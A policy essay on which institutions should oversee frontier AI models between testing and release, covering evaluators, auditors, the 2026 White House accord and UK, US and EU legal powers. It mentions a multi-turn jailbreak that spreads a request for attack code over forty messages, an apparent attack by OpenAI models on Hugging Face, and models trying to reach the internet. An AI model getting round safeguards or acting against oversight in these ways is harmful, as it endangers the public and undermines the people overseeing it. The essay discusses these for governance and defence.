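# Institutions Responsible for AI Models Between Testing and Release

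## The step between testing and release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train these models and sell access to them. Before launching a new model, the company tests it for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. Government institutes, non-profit organisations and commercial firms may test it too. At present, the company itself usually decides after testing whether to release the model, to whom, and with what restrictions. A government that wants to make another institution responsible for this step needs to know what happens during it and who takes part.

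The developer is the company that trains the model and usually decides when to release it. An evaluator, who may work inside or outside the developer, tests the model for dangerous abilities, weak safeguards or unwanted behaviour. Safeguards are measures, such as trained refusals and filters, that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A deployer, such as a cloud platform, bank or hospital, uses the model or offers it to others. A regulator is a public authority that can use the law to demand information, set conditions or impose fines.

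One organisation can fill several of these roles. Anthropic, for example, develops its Claude models, evaluates them and offers them to the public in its own apps. People also confuse the roles, especially those of evaluator and regulator. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the British science and technology department, tests most of the leading models. It has no regulatory power, as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, notes. The EU AI Office, by contrast, is a regulator within the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

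### One model, from training to general use

Anthropic's model of June 2026 is a good example to trace from testing to release because the company published a system card of more than 300 pages about it. Developers issue system cards with most major models to report how they tested them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company released the model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same model with extra safeguards, went to everyone. The record of the model's predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, is fuller for some stages.

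The developer tests the model first, starting before training ends. Anthropic tests "snapshots" saved during training, including a version without safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer gives little evidence of what it could do. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. In one exercise, it paired six biologists with specialists in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist beat all the teams with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. Anthropic's experts write up results like these, collect comments from colleagues and send the file to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who determines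 how the new model changes Anthropic's published risk assessment.

Outside evaluators work on versions of the same model during this period. AISI tested its hacking abilities, the strength of its safeguards and its general behaviour. METR, a non-profit evaluator, looked at whether it could automate AI research, and a panel from the consultancy Deloitte tested its knowledge of biology. The results go back to the developer. Anthropic says they "contribute" to its risk findings and launch decisions, which commits it to little more than considering them.

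Much of the exchange is informal. Xander Davies, who leads a team at AISI that attacks models to find their weak points, told the New York Times that developers try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. The Star reported that his team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI also shares its findings with national security agencies and other governments, according to a UK government factsheet. OpenAI has recently brought some evaluators onto its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first, and sets out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and timing publication.

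Employees start using a model well before the public hears of it. Anthropic gave employees at large an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model in April. Early signs of the model's strength had worried Anthropic, so before giving employees access it held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, to gain assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

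Those weeks matter because a model can do harm inside a company and because staff use reveals faults that formal tests miss. An institution whose duties began at public launch would start weeks too late. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks produced failures that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then partly restored access. For a later model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an evaluation that takes place before internal use and can block it altogether. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now treats internal deployment as a distinct stage between research and external deployment, and the company's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) gives it a separate chapter. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice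 for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise says that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself.

The next step is early access for selected partners. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a few organisations, for defensive security work, because tests had shown that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision to withhold the model from general release did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Star reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and that it published its findings six days after the announcement.

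Anthropic then released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026. Its extra safeguards are classifiers, programs that detect requests on risky subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative", which meant diverting some legitimate scientific work. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised its system card because it had changed how one of these safeguards behaved.

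Deployers come last and know the least. Someone using Anthropic's own app sees a notice when the weaker model has answered. A hospital that has built its own software on Fable 5 instead gets, by default, a refusal with a coded reason, and its programmers have to decide what the software does next. For any other information, the hospital relies on what the developer and the evaluators choose to publish. AISI shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

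### Testing a model and deciding about it

A test shows what a model did under particular conditions. Deciding whether to release, restrict, delay or withdraw the model also requires someone to make judgments that no test supplies about how much risk is acceptable, how well the safeguards will hold up in use, and what the downsides of a delay would be.

Anthropic regarded the crop-disease exercise as the strongest single piece of evidence that the model might be nearing the company's higher biological threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons. The company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that this was "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before, and released Fable 5 with new filters on advanced biology. A more cautious decision-maker could have delayed the release based on the same results.

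On 1 September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had met the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework, and it strengthened the safeguards for the release. Four weeks later, it chose not to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. OpenAI set that bar itself. Under the framework it published in April 2025, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. This separates advice from decisions, but everyone involved belongs to the company.

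Evaluators do not offer to decide whether a model should be released. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in October 2024, says that the science is too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe, and that a test gives a snapshot that helps others judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. Two years of progress have not removed this difficulty, and in one respect have made it worse. Mythos Preview scored so high on many of Anthropic's most objective tests that the tests could no longer measure it, and the company had to rely on performance trends and its own staff's impressions. Weaker measurements leave more of the outcome to the judgement of whoever decides.

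### Five duties

A responsible body, in the sense used from here on, is the institution answerable for the step between testing a model and releasing it. It need not run the tests or take the decision itself. It could hold any or all of five duties:

1. obtain access to the model early enough to test it;
2. ensure that the tests are adequate;
3. pass the findings to whoever makes the release decision, in time to affect it;
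4. see that someone makes a decision and records it, with reasons;
5. check the model after release.

Access comes first because the rest depends on it, but it is fragile. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) stresses that AISI relies on companies' goodwill because it cannot compel them to share their models.

Whether testing is adequate depends largely on time and method. The AI Security Institute's 2024 plan allowed one to two weeks for a round of automated tests with quality checks and a report, and several weeks for deep work with human experts. An evaluator who receives a model ten days before launch can do little beyond the automated round. Developers also make mistakes in their own testing. Anthropic disclosed that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model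 could do.

Passing on test findings, which can seem like clerical work, is the duty that organisations most easily leave to chance. Suppose a developer gives a government institute ten days with an unreleased model. On the eighth day, a tester discovers that the model refuses direct requests for code to attack water-treatment plants but will write it if the user spreads the request over forty messages. The institute sends a report to its contact at the developer, a researcher, who files it as a fault to correct in the next version. The next morning, the launch committee meets with a week-old summary that lists outside testing as "in progress, nothing blocking". It approves the release and records its reasons. Seven weeks later, the monitoring team notices customers using the same trick, searches the files and finds the institute's report. The committee never saw the report because nobody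 was responsible for delivering it, even though the institute had the access it needed, the test was sound, the committee kept a record and the monitoring worked.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety policies, and four more joined later. Twelve had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These policies describe how a company intends to make decisions in general. To understand why a company released a particular model when it did, outsiders need a record of that decision, especially when the policy did not determine the outcome, as with Mythos Preview.

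Checks after release are necessary because the model and the tools around it keep changing. The AI Security Institute says new tests could be justified when the developer connects the model to web search or other tools, lets customers train it further, or increases the amount of text it can handle at once. Outsiders can also publish new software that improves an old model's performance. The developer sees most of the evidence about how the model is used. OpenAI uses findings from monitoring after release and from investigations of serious incidents in its risk assessments. An outside body responsible for these checks would need some way to learn of such findings too.

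### The first government institutes

Government testing of frontier models began in Britain. According to the OECD's AI policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), a British Foundation Model Taskforce was at work from April 2023. That year the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. The Star reports that Sunak later recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". He then called an international summit at Bletchley Park for 1 and 2 November 2023. Before the summit, his government asked developers to publish their safety policies, according to its paper *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). At the summit Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce and was the first government-backed body of its kind. The government renamed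 it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025.

Sunak, who founded the AI Security Institute, argued that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The institute describes itself as a research organisation that tests models before and after launch, informs policymakers and supports companies' "safety-related decisions". It carries out parts of the testing and reporting duties among the five, but it has no say over release, which the developer decides.

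The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department, in the same month as the Bletchley summit. The two institutes signed a memorandum of understanding and began testing models together. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

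Other governments followed, and an international network has linked these bodies since 2024. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have formed similar institutes outside the network. Australia was a member before it had a working institute, and opened its own centre only in 2026. The European Union is represented by its AI Office, which, unlike the British institute, is responsible for enforcing a law.

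## Which body should be responsible

Developers currently carry out most of the five duties themselves. This is awkward for a legislature to change because the people who know a model best work for the company that wants to sell it, while the officials with legal authority over that company usually know much less about the model.

### The developer's own safety team

An in-house safety team works with a model long before outsiders see it. The team can read internal logs, test versions without safeguards and stop an experiment within hours. When OpenAI found that its long-horizon model was failing in ways its tests had missed, it could pause access itself, whereas an outside body would first have had to learn about the failures.

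A developer's internal safety team can do the work behind all five duties, but it reports to executives who may lose money or market position by waiting. If the chief executive overrules the team head's objection to a launch, the public may never find out. A legislature can reasonably require every developer to have a safety team, since outside bodies need someone competent to deal with, but the team cannot answer to the public for its employer's decision.

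### Institutes, regulators and intelligence agencies

A government research institute is the public body most likely to understand the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with recruiting technical specialists into government for less than companies pay. Other national institutes and independent evaluators use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. Developers also have less reason to be guarded with a body that cannot fine them.

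The same lack of power means that an institute can lose its access to models. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI got its access back after 17 days, but no British law would have helped if it had not. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is weaker still. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An institute is well suited to testing models, reporting the results and retesting after release, but another body has to guarantee its access and make sure that the developer acts on its findings.

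A regulator can demand access to a model, require a company to justify its decisions, and run its own tests. ABC News gives the example of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose staff crash cars with dummies inside into walls, publish the data and set national safety standards. An AI regulator would find this hard to copy because experts have not agreed on an equivalent standard test for AI models. Rules also take much longer to write than models take to change, and a developer may tell a regulator less if admitting a problem could lead to a fine.

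In June 2026, the US government used its power over a release without a settled procedure. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic responded by turning off both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's account in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, officials believed they knew of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, while the company thought such a narrow flaw did not justify a recall. No binding framework specified how serious a flaw had to be to justify one, or who should check it. A regulator that can stop a release therefore needs test results it trusts and a published procedure for weighing them.

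An intelligence agency has staff with security clearances, buildings designed for secrets and knowledge of what hostile states are attempting. These advantages matter when a test result is itself dangerous, such as a working attack on widely used software. The June 2026 executive order on AI gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a role in the voluntary federal scheme. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, also chairs the White House's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

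An agency that breaks into foreign computer systems has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws, and may prefer to keep a flaw secret rather than have the manufacturer fix it. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, used a tool that Microsoft said had come from the NSA. The agency's secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking why it had approved a release. It is better for such an agency to test for a few classified risks and warn the other bodies about new threats than to oversee the whole process.

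### Auditors and non-profit evaluators

An auditor, unlike an evaluator, checks whether the company's claims are true and its controls work, which may include repeating some of the tests. Private audit firms can expand faster than a civil service, and boards, insurers and customers are used to relying on them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a service that combines a standard audit of a company's data protection with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments, and so stands to gain if this market grows.

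Auditors can judge whether tests are adequate, report their findings and return after release. Their main weakness is that the developer usually chooses them and pays them. Desai also warns about firms that assess controls they helped to design, and about favourable reports that leave out major risks. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, points out that auditors stake their reputations on their work. Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the American energy company. The threat to reputation is a real incentive, but it did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts, and investors had already lost their money by the time the firm collapsed.

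Specialist non-profit evaluators can study questions that few commercial clients would pay them to study. METR studies whether models can carry out long tasks, and Apollo Research tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them. Their experience makes them valuable for designing and running tests and investigating incidents. But they are small, and a developer can stop inviting them to test its models.

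Outside investigators can also depend on the developer's resources. In 2026, METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR used about $400,000 worth of credits for running AI models, which OpenAI supplied free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model METR used belonged to the same family as one involved in the attack. Another investigator would have struggled to repeat the work without OpenAI's help, though this does not make METR's findings wrong.

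### California's licensed verifiers

Several American states want to make private oversight more reliable by approving the overseers. California's Senate Bill 813 is the best-known attempt, and legislators changed it a great deal before it became law. The 2025 version would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, the developer would have been immune from the resulting claims.

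The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The state's Chamber of Commerce and its association of consumer lawyers both opposed the bill. Certifiers would have been selling something very valuable to developers, giving developers a strong incentive to choose the most lenient certifier. A later version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, replaced this arrangement with a state commission. The commission would have written minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety, and approved a higher tier of auditors to assess companies against the advanced standards.

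Governor Gavin Newsom signed a more modest law on 9 September 2026, without the commission or the immunity. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces its text. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). Applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed testing methods, and the agency must consider how they manage conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the developer market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. The agency must also set procedures for suspending an IVO that, for example, misrepresents its findings or fails to protect its own computers. When a model has caused harm, a court may consider an audit but cannot treat it as conclusive.

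Three features limit what an IVO could contribute to a release. Developers do not have to hire one. The criteria for designation concern models "in operation", so they do not clearly cover testing before launch. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding, but the report need not include the IVO's findings on any particular model. California will therefore have a list of competent testers, but it has not given them access to developers before launch or a way to report to whoever decides on release.

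A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. On 18 November, Newsom published a roadmap for implementing the new laws, which Fathom (2026) welcomed as reflecting many of its recommendations. Virginia has so far only told a legislative commission to study licensing. Illinois has gone furthest. A law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Transparency Coalition adds that the law sets rules on the auditor's access and publishing the results.

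An annual audit can show whether a company follows its own procedures, but it comes too rarely to inform each release decision. OpenAI made its decision on Astra's successor only four weeks after its report on Astra.

### Assurance levels and compulsory testing

The most detailed plan for private oversight comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the whole company as well as its models, because a model can pass every test and still cause harm if thieves steal it or employees use a more dangerous version internally. The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, weak information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would need to interview staff and see the inside of models,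 records of training and computing use, and documents about the company's decisions.

AVERI's plan grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess particular systems. The plan recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information and a wider view of the company, so that they depend less on its own statements. The plan recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
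- **AAL-3** would require auditors to take still fewer of the company's claims on trust. The technology and organisations needed for it do not yet exist.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions. It is also not yet feasible.

On this account, even a good audit today cannot rule out that a company has misled the auditor about something important. A customer or minister who sees only the words "independently audited" would not know that, so every published report should state the level.

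Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, such as after a new release or a serious incident. The auditor would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public would get a summary. They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Employees of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might do this work helped to write the paper. Their experience strengthens its technical advice, but they would also benefit from the demand for audits that the plan would create.

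According to Just Security, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" in an essay of 10 June 2026. The tests would cover four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. His proposal is narrower than AVERI's, which also covers how a company is run, but it would be compulsory.

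Mandatory testing would address the main weakness of AISI and METR, which is that developers can turn their evaluators away. It would also keep careful companies from losing ground to rivals that skip the tests. A law based on Amodei's proposal would still have to specify who decides whether a third party is qualified and what happens after a bad result. If a developer could release a model despite alarming results and without explanation, the law would guarantee testing but leave the release decision with the developer, as it is now.

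### The September 2026 accord

The US government chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though Trump described it as morally binding.

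webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including the risk that they hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work. An outside "auditor or evaluator" makes its own assessment of the same question. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

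The signatories set dates for these steps at a meeting with the White House task force on 3 December. Stan lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls, and try to convene the board committee to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

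The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. Each company will write its own minimum standards, but the deadlines allow it to hire an auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to check.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House statement said that the auditor would "monitor model safety". The accord itself gives the auditor the smaller job of assessing whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". Suppose a company requires staff to review, within 24 hours, every alert about a model trying to reach the internet. The auditor examines 200 alerts and finds that staff reviewed 198 on time. It can report that the control mostly works, but that finding does not establish whether 24 hours is fast enough, how many attempts the system missed, or whether the company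 should release the model. An auditor could also examine those questions, but the accord does not require it to.

The auditor would therefore answer for the accuracy of its own assessment, and the developer would remain responsible for choosing controls, setting the acceptable level of risk and deciding whether to release the model. The accord also does not specify who may act as an auditor or what counts as independence, as Desai points out, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

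The accord improves on California's law in one respect, by naming a board committee as the recipient of the auditor's findings. A board committee has the standing to challenge a chief executive, and a report sent to it is less likely to end up in a researcher's files. But the accord does not require the committee to see the findings before a launch, or to share them with the government. In November, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' progress.

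### Dividing the duties

Giving all five duties to one body would remove the handovers between institutions, where warnings can get lost, as in the earlier example of the test report that never reached the launch committee. A single body also could not blame another for the failure. But it would have to investigate when a model it had tested and allowed onto the market caused harm, and its staff would have strong reasons to conclude that the harm had been unforeseeable or that a customer had misused the model.

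Aviation has dealt with this problem by separating investigation from regulation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety rules, approves aircraft designs and can ground planes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot impose them. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974 because an investigator may have to criticise the department or the FAA. The department must reply in writing to recommendations addressed to it.

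The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show the value of this arrangement. The FAA had approved the design, leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing employees. In September 2019, the NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had not properly considered how pilots would react to several alarms at once, and urged the FAA to change how it handled such assumptions. The FAA would have found it harder to reach that conclusion about its own process.

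The comparison with aviation supports giving the investigation of serious incidents to a separate body, but not dividing the remaining duties among equal bodies, since the FAA is clearly responsible for deciding whether an aircraft may fly. A plane crash is public and leaves wreckage, while most of the evidence about an AI incident is in the developer's logs. An AI investigator would therefore need a legal right to those logs and its own computing budget, so that it did not have to rely on the developer as METR did.

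The most workable arrangement is to make one regulator answerable to the legislature for whether access, testing, reporting and decisions happen as they should. The regulator can leave the testing to organizations with more expertise. A country with a strong government institute could have it test the models, while other countries could license private auditors and inspect their work. In both cases, the developer would still decide whether to release a model, but would have to give the regulator its reasons before launch. A separate investigator would examine serious incidents.

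Deployers need duties too, because they see how a model behaves in a particular hospital or bank. They can test the model on their own tasks, report problems and plan for its withdrawal. Anthropic's customers needed such a plan when the company turned off Fable 5. Deployers cannot repeat a developer's tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and they should not have to.

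| Duty | Design A: government institute tests | Design B: licensed auditors test | Deployers' part in both designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain early access | The regulator requires developers to give the institute access before internal use and before release | The regulator requires developers to hire a licensed auditor and give it the same access | Let evaluators test the model within their products when the setting matters |
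| Ensure adequate tests | The institute runs the tests, with help from non-profit evaluators and, on classified risks, intelligence agencies | Auditors run or check the tests; the regulator licenses auditors and inspects samples of their work | Test the model on their own tasks before relying on it |
| Pass on the findings | The institute sends its report to the developer's board committee and the regulator before the release decision | The auditor sends its full report to the same two recipients by the same deadline | Obtain a summary of the model's known limits from the developer |
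| See that someone decides and gives reasons | The developer decides and sends its reasons to the regulator, which can delay the release | The developer and regulator have the same duties and powers as in Design A | Decide whether to use the model, and record why |
| Check after release | The institute retests after major changes; a separate public investigator examines serious incidents | The auditor retests after major changes; a separate public investigator examines serious incidents | Keep logs, report incidents and maintain a substitute in case the model becomes unavailable |

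## What legal powers the body needs

A regulator that answers for access, testing, reporting and release decisions can achieve little if developers are free to ignore it. Legislatures have made very different choices about how much power to grant. Seven powers, in rising order of how far they intrude on a developer's business, cover the range:

1. Ask for a model. Any public body can do this without a law, and the developer can refuse.
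2. Demand information, such as test results, incident reports or the reasons for a decision.
3. Demand access to the model, so that the body can run its own tests.
4. Publish findings, including those the developer would rather keep private.
5. Impose conditions, such as stronger filters or a release to vetted customers only.
6. Stop a release, or order the developer to withdraw a model already in use.
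7. Fine a developer that breaks the rules or defies an order.

The ranking is rough, since an alarming published result can harm a developer more than a small fine. Fines come last because they mainly support the other powers. A developer that risks nothing by withholding its logs can ignore a demand for them.

The difference between information and access matters most for testing. A body that receives only documents has to trust the developer's own tests, and developers can be late to notice flaws in those tests, as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview. A law on access also has to specify who gets it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, separates access for governments, for independent evaluators, and for the security researchers and companies that use models for defence. A law that gives government testers access to a model does not by itself let them bring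 in an independent evaluator such as METR.

The table shows where the main regimes stood on this scale in early December 2026. The state laws are California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

| Power | UK | US federal government | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a model | Yes | Yes | No testing body | Yes |
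| Demand information | No | No general power over frontier developers | Yes, mainly incident reports and safety documents | Yes |
| Demand access | No | No | No | Yes, to evaluate a model |
| Publish | Yes, within agreements with developers | Yes, within agreements with developers | Developers must publish their own safety documents | Within confidentiality rules |
| Impose conditions | No | Not under the 2026 executive order | No | Yes |
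| Stop a release | No | Not under the 2026 executive order | No | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Fine | No | Not under the 2026 executive order | Up to $1 million per violation; in New York, up to $3 million for later ones | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Britain

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can ask developers to cooperate but cannot compel them. It is a directorate of a government department, so ministers set its tasks and no act of Parliament defines them. AISI says on its website that it researches what advanced AI can do, develops and tests ways to reduce the risks, and works with developers and other governments to influence how companies build AI.

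When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it narrowed the institute's subject matter but did not change its powers. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle did not need a vote in Parliament to make this change, and a successor could reverse it the same way.

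The AI Security Institute has not asked for more power. In October 2026 it wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to work with companies to develop good practice that could later inform formal technical standards. That is a sensible role for a research body, but it leaves open who would require anyone to follow the standards.

On the same day, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, but no British law lets him enforce that.

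Ministers have promised such a law for some time. Labour's 2024 election manifesto proposed binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, later said the government was drafting a bill. ControlAI, which campaigns for AISI to become an independent regulator, says the government also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. In September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October the government was still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

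On 19 October, the government then tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and protects essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as understanding how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Smith (2026) reads the amendment far more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical opinion piece. She says it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require developers to run tests, and impose sanctions on those that refuse.

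If Smith is right, the amendment would take Britain directly from asking for access to demanding it, backed by penalties. She explains that a developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier because an energy company or data centre uses its model. But an unreleased model has no such customers, so the power might reach it only because the developer's older models are already in use. A law written for the step before release would not depend on whether the developer already had such customers.

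Smith also objects that Parliament would have about one day to debate the clause. Supporters of the powers have reason to share her concern, because developers are more likely to contest orders made under a vague clause that Parliament hardly debated.

In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps that a fuller law would need to fill, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent checks on safety claims, evidence of safety before release, mandatory incident reports, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wants controls on training and on developers' internal use of models.

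One of the committee's reasons is that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the public body and the company disagree about safety. Even if AISI had a model for months, tested it well, and concluded that its safeguards were too weak, the developer could still release it. The committee holds that it is for a government accountable to Parliament to decide which risks society should accept.

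### The American executive order

The US federal government involves more institutions in this step than Britain does, but it has hardly more formal power. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. He had withdrawn an earlier version amid concerns that it could hold back American companies, according to *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a multi-step procedure.

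Federal agencies, including the Treasury and the NSA, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to measure how well models can hack. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

The developer chooses whether to take the remaining steps. It may ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order calls for confidentiality, security and intellectual property protections during this period.

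The 30-day period therefore ends before a limited release to partners, which may come well before the public launch. This timing is useful, but the period can still begin after the developer's own staff have started using the model. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview from February 2026, while a 30-day period before the April announcement would have begun in March at the earliest.

The scheme is also narrow in subject, because only hacking ability makes a model "covered". A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone design a pathogen would fall outside it.

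Section 3(c) of the order rules out using any of this to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A separate clause preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. An American developer therefore has no duty to submit a model for testing, but the government can still stop it from offering the model, as it did ten days later when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models.

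The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that classified criteria may leave a developer unable to tell in advance whether its model qualifies. The public also gets no chance to comment on them, as it usually would on a federal standard. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test could help attackers and would let developers train their models to the test. But the government could publish which kinds of ability count and how to dispute a designation without revealing any test questions.

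The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the definition was too narrow, or the review was too short. The briefing also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and does not settle which organisations should do the technical work.

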